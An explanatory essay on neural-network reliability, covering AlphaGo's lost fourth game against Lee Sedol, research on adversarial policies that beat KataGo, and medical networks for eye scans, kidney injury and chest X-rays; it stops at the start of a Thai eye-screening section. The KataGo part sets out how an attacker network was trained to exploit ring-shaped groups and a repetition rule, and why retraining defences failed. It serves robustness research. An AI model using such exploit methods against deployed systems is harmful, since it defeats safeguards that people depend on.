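# AlphaGo and the reliability of neural networks in health care and transport

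## What happened in AlphaGo's lost game, and why does it matter outside Go?

AlphaGo is a computer program that DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built to play Go. In this board game, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. The program relies on neural networks, software that learns from examples. Neural networks now also read medical scans in hospitals and help steer cars. Engineers call such uses safety-critical, meaning a failure can kill or injure people.

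Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo made a bad move partway through, and for several moves afterwards its own estimate still showed it as the likely winner. A neural network that misreads a medical scan or a street in the same way can harm people. The game is also convenient to study because the moves, the program's design and its running estimate of its chances are all on record.

### What a neural network is

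A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, which in Go describe which stones are where and in an X-ray give the brightness of each point in the picture. These numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The last layer's output is the network's answer.

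The network's weights start out more or less random and are set by training, not by hand. The trainers feed in an example whose right answer they know, measure how far the network's output is from that answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. They repeat this for millions of examples.

This yields a formula that fits the examples. Trainers check whether it fits anything else by holding some examples back and testing on those. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes DeepMind's first attempt to train a network for AlphaGo to predict the winner from a position, using positions from complete human games. Successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could memorise games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared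 error (the average of the squared gap between prediction and result) was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions it had not seen. The team then generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game, and the errors were 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on unseen ones. This was a real improvement, but 0.234 is still an average over positions of the same kind as those in training.

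### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every possible sequence of moves. AlphaGo used one network to choose which moves to examine and another to evaluate a position without playing the game out to the end.

The policy network proposes moves by giving each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions held back from training, it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network through self-play, against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. The improved copy beat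 the original in more than 80% of their games.

The value network judges positions. It gives a single number, an estimate of who will win, and it learned from those 30 million self-play positions. If *v* is the network's output for a position, *z* is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and θ stands for the weights, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

(*z* − *v*) × ∂*v*/∂θ.

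If the network gives a position a value *v* of +0.4 and the player loses, the result *z* is −1. Then *z* − *v* is −1.4, and the weights shift to lower the output for that position and similar ones. The value network estimates who would win if two copies of DeepMind's policy network played on from the position. Silver and colleagues wanted to estimate the result under perfect play, but nobody can compute that, so they used this as a substitute.

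AlphaGo combines the two networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating many lines of play from the current position. At each branching point, the simulation follows the move with the highest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the move's probability from the policy network and *N* is the number of earlier visits. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the value network evaluates the position, and a much faster and cruder policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of that game and uses the average to update *Q* for every move along the branch. After all the simulations, it plays the move they visited most.

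The bonus saves computation, but it also makes the search slow to examine moves that the policy network rates as improbable. If two moves look equally good so far, but one has a probability of 30% and the other 1 in 10,000, the bonus for the first stays larger until the search has visited it about 3,000 times. The search can make that many visits near the top of the tree, but several moves down, where each position gets few visits, it may never examine the second move. The probabilities came from the network trained to imitate human players. DeepMind found that a stronger version trained by self-play worked less well inside the search, presumably because humans pick a wider range of promising moves.

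The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described in January 2016 won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. For the Seoul match, DeepMind improved both networks, the search and the hardware, and rated the new version three to four stones stronger (a stone is a free move that the weaker player gets at the start). Beside that rating on its slides, DeepMind cautioned that it was based on self-play. This matters because two versions of one program are likely to misjudge the same types of position. If neither can steer the other into such a position, neither loses a game because of the error, and the rating doesn't reflect it.

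### Game four

Lee had already lost three games to AlphaGo when they played on 13 March. Playing white, he took territory along the edges and in the corners, let AlphaGo build up influence across the top and the centre, and then invaded. Commentators read this as an attempt to stake everything on one fight, since AlphaGo was so good at accumulating small advantages. Lee had been trying this approach since game two without success, according to the match report by Garlock, managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*. For a while it seemed to be failing again, and by move 76 commentators had begun to think he would lose.

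At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone among the black ones in the centre. Gu Li, one of China's strongest professionals, said he had not expected it. In a post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, but its estimate of its chance of winning did not fall sharply until move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports what Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter during the game. He first wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well and realised otherwise only around move 87. He then clarified that he meant the output of the value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". In between, AlphaGo played moves 81, 83 and 85, and Lee strengthened his attack with move 82. The damage dated from move 79, and commentators found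 little wrong with moves 83 and 85.

From move 87 to move 101, AlphaGo played a run of moves that professionals judged very poor. This is probably partly because AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, not its margin. When nearly every line loses, the moves it rates highest may work only if the opponent overlooks something obvious. Those moves lose points when the opponent sees the threat, as Lee did. David Ormerod, who commented on the match for the website Go Game Guru, called them typical errors of programs that use Monte Carlo search. Lee was ahead by move 92. AlphaGo played well again between moves 131 and 141, but it was too late to recover. It resigned after 180 moves, when its estimated chance of winning had fallen below the 20% at which DeepMind had set it to resign.

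Nobody has published a full diagnosis of move 79. Ormerod offered an explanation soon after the game, before any analysis of the program's data was available. Tree search saves effort by neglecting lines that look irrelevant, and he believed it had neglected the line that mattered here. In June, DeepMind's Aja Huang suggested two possible causes in a talk at Leiden University. His slide put a question mark after each, according to a viewer's notes in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover. The answer may have been too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or the value network may have had a weakness because it had seen too few similar positions in training.

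The neglected-line explanation doesn't fully fit the timing. Neglecting Lee's move 78 could explain how AlphaGo got into the position, but by move 79 that stone was on the board. Either the search must have missed a later move in the sequence too, or the value network must have misjudged where the sequence led. A low probability also doesn't stop the search from finding a move. In game two, AlphaGo played move 37, which Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 chance. The search spends most of its effort on AlphaGo's next move, so it could find an improbable move there and still overlook one further ahead. The two causes on Huang's slide can also reinforce each other, since a wrong value steers the search away from the line that would have corrected it.

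Huang said that the latest version found the right reply to move 78, and the viewer's impression was that DeepMind had achieved this mostly by training the networks for longer. Someone in the audience asked how many more such weaknesses the network had. Finding the right reply in one known position doesn't show how many others remain. The next version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its games against strong human players, but researchers have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

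### What the game has in common with other failures

DeepMind's developers did not know beforehand where AlphaGo would go wrong. David Silver, who led the research, said after the game that because the program improves by self-play, it is hard to tell when and where holes in its knowledge will occur. In the statement published by beSUCCESS, a Korean technology news site, he added that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone".

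In an interview some years later, Silver said that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misreading of the position that could last for tens of moves, and that he had therefore predicted a score of 4–1. (If each game carries an independent one-in-five chance of a loss, the probability of exactly one loss in five games is 41%, so his prediction was sensible but also somewhat lucky.) The team knew roughly how often AlphaGo would fail, but could not say which game, position or type of move would trigger a failure. Similarly, a hospital might know what share of scans a network misreads without knowing which patients are affected.

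AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was also no help as a warning, because it did not fall when the position changed. Anyone watching it for signs of trouble would have seen none until move 87. Losing after an estimate of 70% does not by itself show poor calibration, since a well-calibrated program loses three in ten of the games it rates at 70%.

Game five shows how hard it is to recognise such an error from the outside. AlphaGo played an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed a group of its own stones. Silver recalled that the team was convinced until the last few moves that it was watching another delusion. This time AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was right, and it won. In *Game 5*, the commentary that DeepMind published, Fan writes that the data show no confusion of the kind seen in game four, because the estimate barely changed at that point. By move 68 it had passed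 70%. But in game four the estimate had also held at about 70% while the position was already going wrong. A steady estimate is equally consistent with a correct judgement and an undetected error, and in game five only the end of the game showed which it was. Silver concluded that people should trust a system that has surpassed its makers. That may well be good advice for Go, but where an error can injure someone, somebody has to recognise it before the injury happens.

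The public could not have seen the problem in AlphaGo's average results. Its 494 wins in 495 games were against weaker programs, which presumably could not reach or exploit the positions it misjudged. The value network's error of 0.234 had the same limitation, because it was an average over positions from self-play, which almost never produces the kind of position Lee was looking for. A commentator writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, said the loss surprised him. He suggested the name "Kasparov Window" for the stage when a machine's play is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a human can learn to exploit, and thought this stage might last longer than he had supposed.

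### From Go to medicine

DeepMind always meant to apply its work outside Go. In a post after the match, Google wrote that AlphaGo's methods were general enough to use on other problems, and that it hoped its systems would help to solve problems such as disease diagnosis and climate change. GeekWire, a technology news site, listed smartphone assistants, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis among the planned uses. After game four, GeekWire reported, Hassabis told the press that DeepMind had come to Seoul to find AlphaGo's weaknesses and needed a creative genius like Lee to expose them.

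This is a sound way to test a Go program, but it transfers poorly to medicine. Lee was trying to make AlphaGo fail, he could see within a few dozen moves that he had succeeded, and DeepMind lost only one game as a result. Patients do not probe a diagnostic network for weaknesses, and when it misses a tumour, months may pass before anyone finds out. A developer who wants to find such weaknesses before the network is used on patients has to set up a test like game four deliberately.

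DeepMind had entered health care a few weeks before the match. In February 2016 it announced a health division and a first partnership within the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's public health system, with the Royal Free hospital trust in London. Together they developed Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests point to acute kidney injury. Streams used a fixed formula that the NHS had already adopted, not a neural network, so it did not have the problems seen in game four. Those problems became relevant in July, when DeepMind began its work on medical models by announcing a research project with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to train networks on about a million eye scans. Ten years later, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) gives most space to scientific research, above all to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.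 Scientists can check a predicted protein in the laboratory before anyone's treatment depends on it, but a diagnosis in a busy clinic often gets no such check.

### Reliability and safety

Engineers had terms for these problems long before neural networks became common. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, over a stated period or number of uses and under stated conditions. A reliability figure depends heavily on those conditions. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs at five seconds a move, and a stronger version won 80% of its games against Lee at two hours a side, but no one could have calculated either figure from the other.

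A neural network can become less reliable when the data it is used on differ from its training data, a difference that researchers call distribution shift. If Huang's second suggestion is right, move 78 is an example, because Lee led the game into positions that self-play had rarely produced. In a hospital, the shift may come from a change as ordinary as a new scanner, or from patients who are older than those in the training set.

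A single accuracy figure hides too much about a medical test, so doctors use two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. If a network with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, it finds 90 of the cancers and misses 10. It also raises a false alarm for 495 healthy people, so fewer than one in six of the people it flags have cancer. Its overall accuracy is just under 95%. A test that cleared everybody would miss every cancer but still be 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the 10,000 people are healthy.

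Each of those missed cancers is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm. So is a car's failure to detect a pedestrian. Hazards don't always lead to harm, since a doctor may catch the cancer at the next visit and the pedestrian may step back. Safety work consists largely of finding hazards in advance and making them rarer or easier to survive. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a property such as safety, with a justification that others can inspect. DeepMind had good reason to be confident before the match in Seoul, and it had published the design and test results of the earlier version. But none of that would have let an outsider check whether the program still had a weakness like the one Lee found.

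A reliable machine can also be less safe than an unreliable one. A pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein is reliable if it always delivers exactly the dose the nurse types in, because that is all its specification requires. But if the nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump delivers 50 and the patient stops breathing. Suppose a second pump has a faulty sensor that makes it halt needlessly every few hours and sound a loud alarm. Each time, the patient gets no drug and is in pain for some minutes until somebody restarts the pump. The second pump is unreliable, but for this drug it is safer than the first. If the drug were one that kept the patient's heart beating, halting would itself be dangerous.

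## Can a superhuman system still have serious weaknesses?

Go programs have become much stronger since AlphaGo's error in game four against Lee Sedol, which it lost, but they can still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download at the time. They trained a second program that loses to beginners but beat KataGo in more than 97% of games.

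David Wu created KataGo and published it in 2019. It follows the design of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns entirely by playing against itself. A single neural network does the work of AlphaGo's two, and it is trained to predict the moves that the tree search preferred and the results of the games. By 2022, KataGo's training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning.

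Researchers measure a Go program's search in visits, the number of simulations it runs before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

### Training an opponent to find errors

Wang and colleagues trained a new network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. In self-play, a program learns from both sides of the game, but this network learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. They also changed the tree search to predict KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network, whereas a self-play program predicts its opponent's moves using its own.

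For this attack, the attacker needed to be able to feed any position into KataGo's network and use the output, but it could not read the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

The attacking network started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo. The researchers therefore first trained it against early, weak versions from KataGo's published training history, and moved on to a later version whenever it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually gave KataGo more search.

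The first attacker this procedure produced exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the scoring rules in use. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

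The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo and found a different weakness, unrelated to passing. Training this second attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo and 97.3% against the original.

More search helps KataGo, but the attacker still wins most games. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on good home hardware. The researchers also picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each the last point at which KataGo could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

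The attacker that beats KataGo is otherwise a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It gives its opponent a huge lead and relies on capturing one large group of stones, which works only if the opponent fails to defend that group. Wang and colleagues considered its losses to beginners an important check, because a program that was simply stronger than KataGo would not lose to them, so the attacker must be exploiting a specific weakness.

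### The ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then slowly builds a wall around the ring. If KataGo does nothing, the attacker fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures all of it.

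In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse move by move, the attacker opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began to set up the small group at move 20, and from move 74 it built the outer wall over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate in game four also didn't fall when the position changed, but it was only about 70%.

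The ring itself seems to cause the error. The researchers took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The change altered the score by at most a point and didn't affect the best next moves or the survival of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Wu has suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large ring-shaped groups. For instance, a rule that adds up the empty points from stone to stone might count the same points again each time round the ring. Nobody has confirmed the exact mechanism.

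Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These figures are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the attacker was searching as if its opponent were KataGo.

People can use the weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on the same public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring to beat several more top programs. A person can therefore learn a hidden weakness of this kind from one program and use it on another.

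### Three attempts at a defence

The ring attack seemed easy to defend against once researchers had found it, because a novice can learn to avoid it in a few minutes and KataGo can generate as many practice games as its developers can pay for. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a defence that stops only known attacks is of limited use.

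Wu had already begun the first defence in December 2022. He collected positions in which the ring attack was under way, many of them by hand, and had KataGo start about 0.08% of its self-play games from them. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning against the new versions.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it could beat the new KataGo or the computing budget ran out. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

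The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each unit takes its input from a small patch of the board and information spreads outward layer by layer. This might explain why KataGo misjudges a ring stretching across half the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

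All three defences failed against new attackers:

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% |
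| | | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. It leads KataGo to give away two stones when it can't take one back, because doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring, with a different shape or size of group inside it. A human could stop all of them about equally easily, by capturing the small group inside before the attacker captures the ring. The networks learned to handle the variations they had trained on but misjudged the next one.

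The defences did help. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, and the attacker from the last round needed about a quarter of the computing that had gone into the defended program. Defending against one known attack also took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as retraining KataGo. But the retrained KataGo was somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the version it had started from.

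Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. In their test, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can hand individual decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would reliably turn a loss into a win. A perfect player would pass, and so would a program that made only mistakes people also make. None of the defended programs passed, because an amateur can stop these attacks practically every time. The standard also seems fair for medicine, where a patient is unlikely to accept that a machine missed something any junior doctor would have seen.

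Later work on architecture is somewhat more encouraging. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Ju and colleagues set up 24 positions that already contained a ring and had the original attacker play 30 games from each. The attacker beat an ordinary convolutional network in 70.44% of the games and the mixed network in 23.91%. Both networks had learned from human games, so the experiment did not test self-play training. Ju and colleagues also did not train a new attacker against their network, and KataGo's defended versions had looked safe until someone trained new attackers against them.

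### Why self-play leaves gaps

Training lowers a network's average error over the positions it meets. If *d*(*s*) is the share of training positions of type *s*, and *e*(*s*) is the network's average error on them, training reduces the sum

Σ *d*(*s*) × *e*(*s*).

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so any program must generalise to nearly all of them from the few it trains on. Self-play produces the positions that two strong, similar players reach when both are trying to win, and such players rarely build large rings around each other's stones. A type of position that makes up one in a million training positions has only a millionth of the weight in training, however badly the network evaluates it.

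A shared error also tends to go uncorrected when such a position comes up. Suppose the network wrongly rates a ring as safe. In self-play the same network controls the other side, so that side is unlikely to attack the ring. The player with the ring wins as predicted, which seems to confirm the estimate.

Wang and colleagues' attacker found a weakness that self-play had left in KataGo. The researchers had chosen KataGo partly because they expected self-play to have made it hard to beat. Any weakness that is easy to find should come up in self-play and disappear, and mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training stops long before it reaches that ideal.

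Other researchers have tried to widen the range of training positions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Trudeau and Bowling's finding that when every game starts from the opening position, the network gets too little training on positions late in the game. Their method, Go-Exploit, starts some games from stored positions instead. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), this made programs stronger than AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a small board. But the stored positions come from the program's own games and searches, so training will still miss any type of position that neither reaches.

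More training data may not be enough to fix the weakness either. By May 2024 KataGo had been training on ring positions for well over a year and still lost to new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues also found the weakness in a transformer, so they think self-play is the likely cause, though they don't rule out a problem with deep learning in general. They also say a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness.

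### Average-case and worst-case performance

A program's average-case performance is how well it does over the inputs it usually receives. Its worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two networks for reading scans, and 100 of every 100,000 scans show a rare type of tumour. Network A misreads 0.5% of the ordinary scans and 90% of the rare ones, so it makes about 500 + 90 = 590 mistakes. Network B misreads 1% of each kind and makes 1,000 mistakes.

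Network A is clearly better on average, with an error rate of 0.59% against 1% for B. But if somebody could choose which scans to send, A would fail 90% of the time and B still only 1%. KataGo resembles network A, and its attacker steers games into the rare positions where it fails.

A's average error rate can also rise above B's without any attacker. If the rare tumour made up 2% of scans at another hospital, A would make 490 + 1,800 = 2,290 mistakes per 100,000 scans, while B would still make 1,000. A makes more mistakes than B once the rare type exceeds about 0.56% of scans, which a buyer can't work out from A's 0.59% average error rate alone.

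### Nature is not an adversary

The obvious objection to applying lessons from Go to medicine or transport is that a network in those fields usually has no opponent searching for its errors. People occasionally try to deceive such systems, for instance by altering a road sign, but most patients and road users never will.

KataGo's history gives this objection some support. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyze games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their experiment. Large rings are very rare in ordinary games. The 97% win rate comes from an attacker that builds one on purpose, so it doesn't measure how often KataGo fails in normal use, and it would be a mistake to expect a medical network to fail nearly that often.

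The attack on KataGo proves that the error exists, even though years of heavy use had not revealed it. How often such an error matters has to be measured separately, in the place where the network will be used, and the result may be reassuring for one hospital but not for another. An attacker needs a hundred moves of deliberate effort to build a ring around KataGo's stones, whereas a patient with unusual anatomy or a new scanner setting can expose an error without anyone intending it. If a network misreads one scan in 100,000 for such a reason, a service that reads a million scans a year will have ten of these errors.

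It is harder to say how likely a medical or driving network is to have a weakness as severe as KataGo's. These networks learn mostly from recorded examples, so self-play can't reinforce their mistakes. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it ought to be one of the easier places to build a robust system. The rules are exact, an opponent has few legal moves, and the programs are far better than any human. KataGo can also check its initial evaluation by searching ahead, which a network reading a single scan cannot do. The experiments can't show how common such weaknesses are outside Go, but they do show that superhuman average performance is not evidence that a system has none.

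The Go results also suggest how to check a repair. Suppose a hospital reports that a network has missed a certain type of tumour, and the developer adds examples to the training data and tests the network again on similar scans. The network will probably do well. When Wu added positions from two of the newer attackers to KataGo's training, their win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. A new attacker then won 75% of its games against the repaired program. The tumour network's developer should therefore also test it on variations that the repair did not include, preferably ones that somebody else has chosen.

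## Do medical neural networks work as well in hospitals as in tests?

Some medical neural networks work as well in hospitals as in tests. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used one found more breast cancers than radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Other networks did well in tests but had trouble with a different make of scanner, X-rays from another hospital or poor-quality photographs.

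Most of these tests use stored scans or records that the researchers held back from training, so the test cases usually come from the same hospitals and machines as the training cases. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, which covers chest X-rays, warns that developers who test only on such cases often overlook how poorly a network does on data from elsewhere.

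### A second make of eye scanner

DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital published the main results of their joint project in 2018, in a paper by De Fauw and colleagues. Their system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to show the layers of the retina in detail. It sorts patients by how soon they need to see a specialist, as urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

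*Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment* describes the system's two neural networks. A segmentation network marks the signs of disease in the scan. A classification network then uses the marked scan to produce a diagnosis, a referral and a confidence score. The system can recognise more than 50 eye conditions and bases the referral on the most urgent one it finds.

DeepMind and Moorfields compared the system with four ophthalmologists and four optometrists from the hospital. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*, a review article, the system chose the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best specialists were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases, and the other six in 10% to 24.1%. The review treats the best two as about equal to the system. The system made no errors among the patients who needed urgent referral.

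Although the scans came from 37 devices at different Moorfields sites, the system did not work reliably on a second make of scanner until DeepMind retrained it. The number of makes matters more than the number of machines, because two machines of the same model produce very similar pictures, while each make has its own brightness, grain and sharpness. These differences change the numbers the network receives, even when a doctor would see the same swollen retina in pictures from either make.

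The two-part design makes this problem easier to fix. The segmentation network turns the raw scan into a map of the eye's tissues and lesions, and the classification network works only from that map, which should look much the same whichever machine took the scan. When a hospital buys a new make of scanner, the developers can retrain the segmentation network on its scans without changing the classification network.

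But somebody has to notice that the equipment has changed. A new scanner is obvious, but a manufacturer's software update could alter the images without anyone telling the network's developers. The network's confidence scores may not reveal the change either, because it learned to estimate its confidence on scans made before the change.

### Predicting kidney injury in veterans

DeepMind's next large medical project dealt with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects roughly 10–20% of adults in hospital. The Streams app alerted staff once a patient's blood tests showed signs of an injury. In 2019, Tomašev and colleagues published a neural network designed to predict the injury before it happened.

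They trained and tested it on the records of 703,782 adults from 1,243 facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The network is recurrent, so it reads a patient's record as a sequence of events in time, and it updated its estimate for every six hours of the stay. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, a review of such predictors, reports that it predicted 55.8% of all episodes of kidney injury in hospital, but 90.2% of the most serious ones, in which the patient later needed dialysis.

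The review also gives an AUROC of 0.921 for predictions up to 48 hours ahead. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the probability that a network predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen case that ends in the disease than for a randomly chosen case that does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 2% of the six-hourly checks come shortly before an injury, and the alarm goes off in 55% of those and in 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 checks, it goes off correctly 110 times and falsely 196 times. Over a ten-day stay, a patient who has no injury goes through 40 checks, and if each carried an independent 2% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 55%. Real checks on one patient are not independent, so false alarms would tend to fall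 on the same patients. Nurses who answer nearly two false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the alarms.

The data also included few women, because most American veterans are men. If women made up 5% of the patients, and the network predicted 56% of the men's injuries but only 28% of the women's, it would still predict 54.6% of all injuries, assuming that men and women had injuries equally often. Under the same assumption, it would predict only 42% in a hospital where half the patients were women.

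Patients differ between hospitals in more than sex. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* tested a different kidney-injury predictor, built in one American health system, in five others. Patients aged 18 to 25 made up 5.1% of the total in the original system and 2.2% in one of the others. All five had lower rates of kidney injury overall, but three had higher rates of moderate and severe injury. An alarm threshold that works well in one of these systems could therefore give too many false alarms, or miss too many serious cases, in another.

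The wider literature has the same weakness. *Characterization of Risk Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury* reviewed 150 predictors, tested on a total of 14.4 million people. Their average performance looked good, but it varied greatly between studies, and only geographic region helped to explain the variation. The reviewers considered most of the studies to be at high risk of bias. According to *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, several predictors have an AUROC above 0.90 on the data their developers used, but researchers have seldom tested them the way a ward would use them, with a new estimate every few hours. Some of these predictors may help patients, but so far there is little evidence either way.

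### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A network can also score well in a test for a reason unrelated to medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions, including 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They trained several networks on X-rays from different selections of hospitals, then tested each network on held-back X-rays from the same hospitals and on X-rays from other hospitals.

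The networks had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. This helps in a test if pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, because the network can adjust its estimate of the risk without using any information from the lungs. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the disease.

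A made-up example shows how a network can score well by using a shortcut. Hospital A contributes 10,000 X-rays, of which 3,000 show pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 10,000, of which 100 do. The network learns only to tell the hospitals apart, and it rates every X-ray from A as high-risk and every X-ray from B as low-risk. It catches 3,000 of the 3,100 cases, a sensitivity of 97%, and its AUROC is 0.78. These results would look promising, but within either hospital the network can't tell sick patients from healthy ones. If a third hospital's X-rays looked like B's, it would miss every case there.

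Ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from learning this shortcut, because learning to use a consistent mark in the corner of the X-ray may lower its error sooner than learning to use a faint shadow on the lung. Holding back some X-rays for testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on those too. KataGo's misjudgement of large rings of stones may have a similar cause.

Developers can look for such shortcuts by calculating the score separately for each hospital, or by testing the network at a hospital that supplied no training data. Both checks can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. For example, if hospitals everywhere use a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to walk, a network could learn to recognise the machine and lose little accuracy when moved to a new hospital. It would do worst on patients who walked in with early pneumonia, for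 whom a warning is probably most useful.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and around 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes for specialists to examine. Google built a neural network that could grade the photographs on the spot.

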